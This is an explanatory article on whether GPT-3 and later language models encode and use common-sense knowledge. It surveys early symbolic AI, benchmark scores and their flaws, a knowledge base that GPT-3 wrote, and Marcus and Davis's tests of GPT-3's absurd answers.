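# Common-Sense Knowledge in GPT-3 and Later Language Models, and Whether They Act on It

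## What is common sense, and how could a text predictor learn it?

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about everyday objects, people, time and conduct, and therefore seldom states. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers tried to give machines this knowledge by writing it down, with limited success. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and any common sense it has comes from that learning. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI presented in 2020, is a much-discussed early example. It answered many questions that call for common sense, although nobody had written the answers into it, but it also gave some absurd answers. How much common sense a model has learned is a separate question from how much that knowledge affects what it does.

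Common sense includes physical, social, temporal and moral knowledge. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each of the first three: a car is heavier than an apple, a person will feel happy after receiving gifts, and cooking an egg takes less time than baking a cake. An example of moral common sense is that someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder ought to return it. Ordinary situations combine these kinds of knowledge. Deciding when to return the ladder, for instance, takes some idea of how long the neighbour can do without it and how annoyed he will be if it comes back late.

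### Why common sense was hard to program

In the early and influential paper *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960), one of the founders of AI research, described a program called the advice taker, which would hold facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce what to do from them. He had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and of anything people tell it.

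His worked example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program starts from premises such as *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)*, *at(car, home)* and *at(airport, county)*. Under its two rules, a person can walk between two places in a walkable area, and can drive between two places in a drivable area if he is in his car and the car is at the starting place. The home is walkable and the county is drivable. Given the goal *want(at(I, airport))*, the program derives its first action, *do(go(desk, car, walking))*, which means walking from the desk to the car.

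The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the example in the discussion printed with the paper. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper and that the right plan depends on the time of the flight, which the premises leave out. More fundamentally, he objected that a machine with millions of facts in its memory must first pick out the few that bear on the problem, and he doubted that any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy had sketched an answer, which was to file each rule under the kind of goal it serves, so that the goal of being somewhere would lead the program to the rules about travel. He granted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but held that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small one. Bar-Hillel's objection applies beyond the advice taker, to any system that stores more than it can use at once.

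McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the "frame problem", in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden. Anyone can see that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules establish only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer can add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action doesn't change, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. With 100 actions and 50 properties, that is nearly 5,000 axioms.

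Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved. Deciding which facts are relevant is still harder. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update the position of the cup and of any spoon in the cup, but it need not reconsider the date or the temperature. Which facts matter depends on the task, and writing a rule to tell tasks apart also requires judging what matters about them.

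Other researchers hoped that sheer quantity would help. Doug Lenat launched the Cyc project in 1984 to encode common sense by hand. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work. Cyc uses an inference engine, a program that derives the logical consequences of stored statements. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc flagged possible insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with its rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

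Liu judges the project a failure because the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper sympathetic to the goal, says that Cyc got a lukewarm reception outside its own company and suggests that its closed design was partly to blame. Unlike with a language model, a person can inspect every step of an argument Cyc produces and trace each premise to its source, an advantage that Lenat and Marcus (2023) stress in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They propose combining the two kinds of system.

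### Language models, GPT-3 and prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the model reads real text and at each position receives a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty. The model's predictions are judged only against what people wrote, and nobody labels any of that text as true or sensible.

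Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and they trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered for quality, and 22% came from a more select collection of web pages. Two collections of books supplied 8% each, and English Wikipedia supplied 3%.

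A person uses such a model by writing a prompt, which is text for the model to continue. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains a question or instruction but no solved examples. A few-shot test puts some solved examples first. GPT-3 was typically given between 10 and 100, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. The examples do not change the model's parameters, so any benefit from them lasts only as long as the prompt.

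Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 as a base model, which is a language model before any training to be an assistant. To turn a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, a developer trains it further, usually on sample conversations and human judgements of which answers are better. This difference affects how to interpret a bad answer. A base model continues a text, and on the web a question may be followed by a joke, an error or five more questions, so any of these can be a good prediction. An assistant's further training makes it more likely to answer. The base model is still better for measuring what a model learns from prediction alone because, as Hoffmann and colleagues explain, after further training on common-sense questions it is hard to separate what the model had already learned from what that training added.

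### The trophy and the suitcase

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed testing machines with sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine must say which object is too big, and the correct answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase, so a rule such as "choose the first object" gets exactly one of the two versions right.

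Suppose a text contains the sentence and the question, followed by "It is the". A model that has learned which words tend to occur together, but nothing about containers, has little basis for preferring "trophy" to "suitcase". If it gives each a probability of one half, its penalty is one bit (using base-2 logarithms). A model that has learned how size relates to fitting can do better. "Fit in" marks the suitcase as the container, and things fail to fit when the contents are too large or the container is too small, so "big" points to the trophy and "small" to the suitcase. If this model gives the right word a probability of 95%, its penalty is about 0.07 bits.

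Encoding the fact that large things do not fit in small ones reduces a text predictor's error only slightly on any one sentence. But the same fact also helps it predict texts about parking spaces, outgrown shoes and sofas that get stuck in doorways, so encoding it can reduce total error more than memorizing any single sentence would. The fact helps with all these texts because the people who wrote them knew it and chose their words accordingly.

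Levesque and colleagues wrote that a large corpus of English "would likely not help much". That was reasonable for methods that count which words appear near each other, because "big" and "small" appear near similar words. A language model bases its predictions on the whole preceding passage, including the order of the words, so it can use relations that such counts miss.

Their worry still applies in another form, since training favours any pattern that lowers the penalty, including shallow ones. They warned against test sentences such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", where the usual association between racecars and speed gives the answer away, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. A model that gets the racecar version right may have learned about overtaking, or only that racecars are fast.

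### What people leave unsaid

But people rarely write down what their readers already know, so text gives a distorted picture of the world. Gordon and Van Durme named this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is roughly that people in conversation should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Similarly, news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes this example from Gordon and Van Durme.

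If a model merely copied frequencies, then, more reading could make it worse. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested this with colours. In Google's collection of digitised books "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, ranked green highest when they asked for the colour of most bananas. They then put a similar question to larger models about hundreds of objects and compared the likeliest colour word with human judgements. For the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in the books is right 43.9% of the time. The four versions of GPT-3 scored as follows (sizes are estimates, because OpenAI had not published them):

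| Version of GPT-3 | Zero-shot | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |

Without examples, only the largest version beat the word counts. Across all 521 objects in the few-shot test, agreement between the models' answers and the word counts rose with model size and then levelled off, while agreement with human judgements kept rising. That is hard to explain if GPT-3 simply reproduced how often a colour word appears beside a noun.

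This does not show that large models escape reporting bias in general. Liu and colleagues note that the Google books are not GPT-3's training text, and that the model might draw on longer passages that state the colour outright, or on the way writers use words like "most". Colour is also a single, simple property. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) holds that the bias still makes it harder for models to separate likely events from unlikely ones. The paper also mentions a parallel in blind people, who depend on language to learn the colours of animals. Their beliefs about those colours fit the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

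### Encoding, eliciting and acting on a fact

"GPT-3 has common sense" can mean at least three things. A model encodes a fact if it contains that information. People can elicit the fact if some question or method brings it out. The model acts on the fact if the fact determines what the model chooses or recommends. A model may encode a fact that no one can elicit, or fail to act on one that people can elicit.

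Suppose a base model encodes the fact that a foil tray should not go into a microwave oven. If someone types "Can I microwave a foil tray?", the model might treat the question as the start of a forum post and write more of the post instead of an answer. A prompt laid out as a safety leaflet, with a few questions already answered, might elicit the fact. Now suppose an assistant answers the direct question correctly every time. It might still fail to use the fact when giving advice. For example, if a user writes that last night's curry is still in its foil tray and asks for the quickest way to heat it, the assistant might recommend microwaving it for two minutes at full power.

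The colour test shows the first of these gaps. Five worked examples raised the largest GPT-3's score from 71.2% to 82.3% on objects with one typical colour. Five examples cannot teach the colours of 198 objects, so the model probably already had the information for many of the additional correct answers, and the examples helped it use that information. Hoffmann and colleagues found that prompt format and scoring method, which have little to do with common sense, could shift a model's results by up to 19%. A wrong answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

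The second gap is the one Bar-Hillel's objection described, and people have it too. A novice chess player who knows all the rules still overlooks what a move will allow. A quiz cannot detect this gap because its questions already point to the relevant fact. The experimenter has to leave the model to notice the fact, then change it, for example by putting the curry in a china bowl, and see whether the advice changes.

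## Which tests showed common sense in GPT-3?

Most of the early evidence for common sense in GPT-3 came from multiple-choice tests, usually called benchmarks. Brown and colleagues reported its scores on five of them. Each PIQA question describes an everyday task, such as making Halloween lanterns, and lists two ways of doing it. Each HellaSwag question contains the start of a video caption or a set of instructions, followed by four possible continuations. In StoryCloze, the model chooses the correct last sentence of a five-sentence story. Winograd is a set of 273 sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, and WinoGrande is a larger, harder set of the same kind.

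| Test | Chance | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 95.6% |
| StoryCloze | 50% | 83.2% | 87.7% | not reported |
| Winograd | 50% | 88.3% | 88.6% | a few points above GPT-3 |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 94.0% |

GPT-3 did far better than chance on every test but worse than people wherever a human score was available. On PIQA, it beat the previous best system, which had been trained on PIQA's own examples and scored 79.4%. On the other four tests, systems trained on the test's own examples still beat GPT-3. Putting solved examples in the prompt added 7.5 points on WinoGrande but almost nothing on HellaSwag or Winograd.

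GPT-3 was trained on text from the web, which may have included some of the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove such overlaps from the training text, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. They flagged every question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 on the rest. They flagged 29% of PIQA, and the score on the remaining questions was 3 points lower. They flagged 45% of Winograd, and the score fell by 2.6%. A manual check found 132 of the Winograd sentences in the training text, though in a different format.

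The lower PIQA score may have a cause other than memorization. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove this and marked both results with an asterisk. Even with the three-point drop, GPT-3 scores well above chance.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports an informal observation that GPT-3 had trouble with "common sense physics" despite its good PIQA score, on questions such as whether cheese will melt if someone puts it into the fridge. Such errors resemble the absurd answers for which GPT-3 became famous. GPT-3 could do well on PIQA and still make them because PIQA always supplies a good answer for the model to recognize, while an open question requires the model to write its own.

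### Scoring by average log-probability

In these tests GPT-3 did not have to name an option. Brown and colleagues calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the question, and counted the option with the highest score as GPT-3's choice. For most tests the score was the average log-probability of the tokens. For an answer of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

score = (1/n) × [log P(w₁ | question) + log P(w₂ | question, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

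Suppose the question is how to dry wet shoes, and each word of the answer is one token. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Probability of each word | Product | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stuff them with newspaper | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.01 | −1.15 |
| freeze them | 0.04, 0.5 | 0.02 | −1.96 |

"Freeze them" has the higher total probability, but mainly because it is shorter, so its probability is a product of fewer fractions. Averaging corrects for length, and the newspaper answer then scores higher, at −1.15 compared with −1.96.

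As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, this correction by averaging tends to favour longer answers, because later words have more text before them and are therefore easier to predict. When they tested how the method of questioning affects scores, the scoring rule mattered more than the prompt format. A model with 7 billion parameters scored from 50.8% with the worst settings to 70.5% with the best on HellaSwag, and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA.

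### How much of the score needs the question?

A model could prefer the newspaper answer for reasons unrelated to wet shoes. Suppose that, without the question, the four-word newspaper answer has a probability of 0.0005 and "freeze them" has 0.01. Their average log probabilities per word are then −1.90 and −2.30, so the model still chooses the newspaper, and its correct answer is not evidence that it connected newspaper with drying. A model's answer-only baseline is the score it gets when it chooses among the answers without seeing the question.

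Brown and colleagues did not report this baseline for GPT-3, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured it for Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model. Gopher's ordinary zero-shot scores are within a point of GPT-3's on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, so its baseline is probably informative about GPT-3 too. Hoffmann and colleagues also used Social IQa, a three-option test about people's motives, feelings and likely next actions.

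| Test | Chance | Without the question | With the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 points |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.9 points |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 points |

WinoGrande gives the clearest evidence of common sense. Gopher did no better than guessing without the beginning of each sentence, which serves as the question, so almost all of its gain over chance came from relating the end of the sentence to the beginning. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or more correctly resolved, for example, that if Adam loved dogs and Jason was afraid of them, only Adam petted the poodle. But every model Hoffmann and colleagues tested, including Gopher, failed to identify who felt exultant when Justin hit Logan's pitch for a home run.

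Gopher scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, 54 points above chance, but it could get 32 of those points from the endings alone. The other 22 points are good evidence that it used the beginning of the story, though far less than its overall score suggests.

Of the four tests, Gopher scored highest on PIQA, but seeing the question raised its score there by only 7.3 points, the smallest gain of the four. Physical knowledge may still account for more than those 7.3 points. A person who saw only the two solutions might use common sense to reject one that could not work for any purpose. Gopher may have done something similar, or it may have picked up on differences in wording. The PIQA scores can't distinguish between these two explanations for the rest of its performance.

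Social IQa has little answer-only bias, so the 13.9 points are fairly good evidence that Gopher encodes some knowledge about people. But it got half the questions wrong, while people score 84%, which suggests that it encodes, or can use, rather little. Its score rose to 57.5% with 64 solved examples in the prompt. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute that gain to the examples making the test's unnatural wording more familiar, so Gopher probably failed some zero-shot questions because the prompt didn't elicit knowledge it had encoded.

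Larger models gained more from seeing the question. On HellaSwag, the gap between scores with and without the question grew from 2.2 points for the smallest model in the study, which had 44 million parameters, to 22.1 for Gopher. On WinoGrande, it grew from 2.8 to 20.3. On PIQA, it grew only from 2.4 to 7.3, while the answer-only score rose from 60.2% to 73.2%, so much of the apparent progress on PIQA would have occurred even without the questions.

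Another way to control for the wording of the answers is to score the change that the question makes:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. In the shoe example, the question makes the newspaper answer 20 times as probable (from 0.0005 to 0.01) and "freeze them" only twice as probable (from 0.01 to 0.02). The newspaper answer therefore scores higher, at 3.00 against 0.69. The answer-only baseline could not show this effect of the question. Neither method identifies which fact in the question made the difference, whereas changing a single fact would.

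### A knowledge base written by GPT-3

Multiple-choice tests also don't show what GPT-3 would write without options to choose from. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write a common-sense knowledge base and asked people to judge the entries. They modeled it on ATOMIC, a knowledge base that people had written. Each entry links an everyday event to something that follows from it or explains it, such as "X steals his grandfather's sword" and "is punished by his grandfather".

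West and colleagues first gave the largest version of GPT-3 lists of ten events, drawn at random from 100 good ones in ATOMIC, and let it continue each list. This produced 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in ATOMIC. A smaller version of GPT-3, called Curie, then wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven headings, including what person X needed beforehand, how X would feel and what might prevent the event. They used Curie because 12 million requests to the largest version would have cost too much. After they removed duplicates and fragments, about 6.5 million entries remained.

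Three paid raters judged each entry in a sample. West and colleagues also trained a separate model, the critic, on human judgements of GPT-3's entries and used it to discard those that people would probably reject. The critic could recognize, for example, that someone who cannot find his shirt is therefore not wearing it.

| Knowledge base | Entries | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
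| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| Light filtering | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| Strict filtering | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The unfiltered figure of 78.5% measures GPT-3 alone, because the critic adds human judgement. GPT-3 was about 8 points worse than the people who wrote ATOMIC, but this is still strong evidence that it had encoded common sense, since there were no badly written wrong options to give the answer away. Generating entries was also cheaper than collecting them by hand, as earlier projects had done. West and colleagues estimate that the machine-written entries cost about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for a tenth as many human-written ones.

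West and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on events it had not chosen, taken from ATOMIC and absent from its prompts. Raters accepted 73.3% of its inferences, so GPT-3's freedom to choose familiar events doesn't explain much of the earlier result. Vague answers may explain more. The million or so entries about how X feels contain only about 2,000 different answers, and a word like "happy" is acceptable after many events. The acceptance rate also measures only how often the entries are sensible, not how much of common sense they cover. All seven headings concern the causes and effects of what people do, and West and colleagues left physical and temporal common sense to later work.

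### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use HellaSwag to compare models, including in the technical reports of recent open models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that it measures common sense poorly. HellaSwag's makers took the correct endings from existing text and used the original GPT, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, to write the wrong ones. They then kept the wrong endings that looked plausible to a language model but nonsensical to people.

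Chizhov and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its labels with human annotators' labels. Gemini flagged grammar or spelling errors in 24.1% of the correct endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. It also flagged an utterly implausible wrong ending in 85.1% of the questions. One of these endings was advice to improve the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Gemini classified 8% of the questions as having more than one correct answer.

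They then removed the questions, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done, and found that about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, and because a model that uses the question may reach the same answer it would have guessed without it. Most of the models were also small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A larger one, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, chose the correct answer about 92% of the time with the question and 70% without it, so the question clearly mattered, but far less than it would on a sound test.

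Chizhov and colleagues also ran this check on other benchmarks, using a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The last row shows results for the English part of Global PIQA, a hand-corrected multilingual successor to PIQA.

| Test | With the question | Without the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 14.6 points |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 9.1 points |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 9.3 points |
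| Global PIQA, English | 84.6% | 79.7% | 4.9 points |

WinoGrande is again the only test on which the model scores at chance without the question. Global PIQA has fewer language errors than PIQA but is even easier to answer without the question, so correcting the language did not remove the cues that reveal the answers. Chizhov and colleagues also mention a 2023 survey by Ernest Davis, who helped propose the Winograd test, that found widespread quality problems across more than 100 common-sense benchmarks.

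Qwen's score of 92% on HellaSwag is close to the human score of 95.6%. Perhaps one question in twelve has several acceptable answers, so the last few points may reflect the test's faults as much as the model's ability.

For each test, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a straight line to their models' accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, then extended it to the human score. The line reached human level at 1.4 trillion parameters on HellaSwag, 102 trillion on PIQA, more than 2,000 trillion on WinoGrande and more than 10¹⁸ on Social IQa. They concluded that making models larger might not be enough to reach human performance in the near future.

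On HellaSwag, Qwen came within a few points of human level at about a fortieth of the forecast size. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Qwen had further training as an assistant and saw all four options side by side. But under average log-probability, the type of score used for Gopher, the two 32-billion-parameter models in the study still got about 84% and 87%. Gopher got 79.1% with about nine times as many parameters. On PIQA, Gemma got 86.4%. A straight line through the six scores that Hoffmann and colleagues published reaches that level only at about 1.5 trillion parameters, over a hundred times Gemma's size.

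The forecast was far too pessimistic about HellaSwag, and probably about PIQA. It covered models of different sizes trained on the same text, so it could not account for better training. Chizhov and colleagues cannot rule out that some newer models were trained on the test questions, which would also raise their scores. Gemma scored lower on WinoGrande than Gopher, but the two studies may have posed the questions differently. Gemma also has 12 billion parameters, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

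### Common sense as agreement with people

All these tests are scored as if each question had one answer that any sensible person would give. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, dispute that assumption. They cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers in common-sense benchmarks. Their own study has no official answers. Instead, they used ratings from 2,046 people, who had each been shown 50 of 4,407 statements and asked whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. They then asked 35 language models the same two questions.

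A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its own opinion matches the majority's. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority opinion. The overall score is the square root of their product, so a model with 64% consensus and 81% awareness would get √(0.64 × 0.81), or 72%. Nguyen and colleagues score people the same way, which lets them rank each model among the people.

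Of the 35 models, 25 ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but some small or old models matched much larger and newer ones. The set includes GPT-5, though most of the models are from 2023 and 2024.

The statements used in the test help explain why these rankings seem to conflict with near-human benchmark scores. Only 1,602 of them state facts, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church. The other 2,805 are opinions, many of them sayings. For example, 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Two changed votes would have reversed that majority, so a model that disagrees is hardly missing something nearly everyone knows. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only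 statements of fact, or only statements about the physical world, almost all the models scored significantly higher.

The study also compared the models with people as a group. It treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, then calculated how widely that population would share each belief. The best correlation between a model's results and the human results was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.60, but that was still higher than any model's correlation with people.

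GPT-3.5 reached 0.33 on this measure and the newer GPT-4o only 0.13. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. A model that answers "yes" with near certainty cannot represent a population in which 57% agree, even if it could correctly state that opinion is divided.

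## Why did GPT-3 give absurd answers?

The best-known collection of GPT-3's absurd answers appeared in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis in the August 2020 MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Most of the prompts were the beginnings of short stories about everyday life, which GPT-3 then continued.

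In one story, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, the host of a dinner party wants to move a table that is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw, a saw built into a workbench, and remove the top half. In a third, a guest without a spoon stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The prompt broke off at "a bad idea because". GPT-3 continued with "it kept falling on the floor" and then wrote about the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

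Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing about the world. If so, it lacked the knowledge these stories call for. But it may have had the knowledge and not used it because of how the prompt was written. Or it may have continued each story the way an author plausibly would, and authors sometimes write foolish things.

### Selected prompts and random answers

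Marcus and Davis (2020) published their full list of results, covering 157 tests, as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably, without counting how many they dropped. The list therefore shows that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but not how often it did.

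Chance also affected the answers. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks the next token from the model's probabilities. If token i has probability pᵢ, the program picks it at temperature T with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token. If the model gives "No" a probability of 60% and "Yes" 40%, the answer at that setting is always "No", but at a temperature of 0.7 it is "Yes" about 36% of the time.

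Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, with some smaller adjustments. In the first 43 tests on the list, mostly about drinks, food and furniture, GPT-3 succeeded in 13 of 22 at temperature 0 but only 2 of 21 at the other settings. It failed the lemonade story at 0.7, but at 0 it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted. On the dinner party prompt, it failed at 0 by having the door sawed and succeeded at 0.7 by having the table taken apart. The magazine article printed only the failures from these two pairs. But the screening may explain part of the gap between the settings. If AI Dungeon also picked tokens at random, which would suit a storytelling game, then the screening selected prompts that tended to fail under such settings.

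The economist Gary Smith saw the same variation in early 2022, when he asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" When he asked twice more in March, he got a sensible "no" both times. Other answers improved overnight. One day GPT-3 gave no definitive answer to whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat, and the next day it recommended the match.

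Smith suspected that OpenAI was paying people to correct the answers by hand. The company denied it, and he withdrew the claim. But OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and that version probably gave the better answers about the stairs. The campfire answer may have changed by chance, since someone who later asked the question several times got both good and bad answers.

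The blogger Scott Alexander also retested GPT-3 in 2022, using six prompts that it had failed in the magazine article. It got four right, one wrong and one doubtful. But Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that a retest of past failures can detect only improvement. If GPT-3 had a 50% chance of success on each prompt every time, it would get at least four of the six right in about a third of such retests without having improved. When they reran 80 of their original examples, 40 succeeded, 32 failed and 8 were flawed, a success rate of 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The new version went off topic less and said to turn the dining table sideways, but it also got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. For example, when six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, the old version correctly counted seven but the new one counted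 five.

Selection bias could explain part of the five-point gain. Marcus and Davis chose the prompts because a version of GPT-3 had failed them once, and some of those failures would have been due to chance.

### Was the knowledge missing?

GPT-3's results on WinoGrande and the knowledge base it wrote for West and colleagues are good evidence that it had learned something about the world, but it could still have lacked many facts. Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, looked for such gaps by asking about things too mundane for anyone to write down. GPT-3 correctly said that a toaster is heavier than a mouse, but then said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. It got four of five such questions right, and Lacker suggested that no web page compares the weights of toasters and pencils.

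A simpler possibility is that GPT-3 was repeating the last object mentioned. It named the second of the two objects in all five answers, and the second object was the heavier one in four of the questions. A program that always named the second object would have had the same score. The questions are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-3 had learned how much a toaster weighs. Asking each one in both orders would have given much better evidence.

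The juice story has a similar problem. Marcus and Davis also replaced the grape juice with a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and at temperature 0 the drinker ended up in hospital each time. With grape juice he died. They attribute the death to the wording, because in other texts phrases about being unable to smell a drink and swallowing it anyway often come before a disaster. This is plausible, but if the wording decided the ending, the story does not show whether GPT-3 had learned that grape juice is harmless. The endings with bleach do not show that it had learned that bleach is dangerous either, although Marcus and Davis counted them as successes.

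Their flour prompts are better evidence of a gap. In these prompts, someone who needs flour to make bread finds that dishwashing detergent has been dumped on top of it. At both settings in 2020, GPT-3 had the baker dig through the detergent to reach the flour. The 2022 version suggested sifting the detergent out or washing it off, though it added that getting a new sack would be easier. The story doesn't read like the setup for a joke or a disaster, and the error persisted across settings and models. Either GPT-3 had not learned that detergent spoils flour, or it had learned this but consistently failed to use it when prompted this way.

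### How much a better prompt could repair

Lacker also asked nonsense questions. GPT-3 replied that the sun has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. He took this to mean that GPT-3 could not recognise nonsense or admit ignorance, but added that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically. His prompt, OpenAI's default, began with five factual questions and a straight answer to each. A text that starts like this will probably continue with more straight answers.

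Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon tried another prompt, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. The prompt introduced the text as a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it gave two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense questions. Cammarata said that GPT-3 is "not trying to be right" and completes the text with what the AI in the story would do. Other users got good answers to common-sense questions by writing that the physicist Stephen Hawking was answering them.

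Marcus and Davis report that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly, choosing "This is a safe mixture", when the prompt said that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and listed two options. They did not accept this as a defence of GPT-3, because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. Users cannot rely on the model for advice if they must already know the answer to recognise a good prompt.

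A right answer found by trying several prompts may also be due to chance. If a model is only guessing between two possible answers, the chance that at least one of k prompts yields the right one is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, or 97% for five prompts. The knowledge comes from the tester, who recognizes the right answer and stops there. In the juice example, a model that always chose the second option would also have been right, but it would have failed a second question in the same form about bleach.

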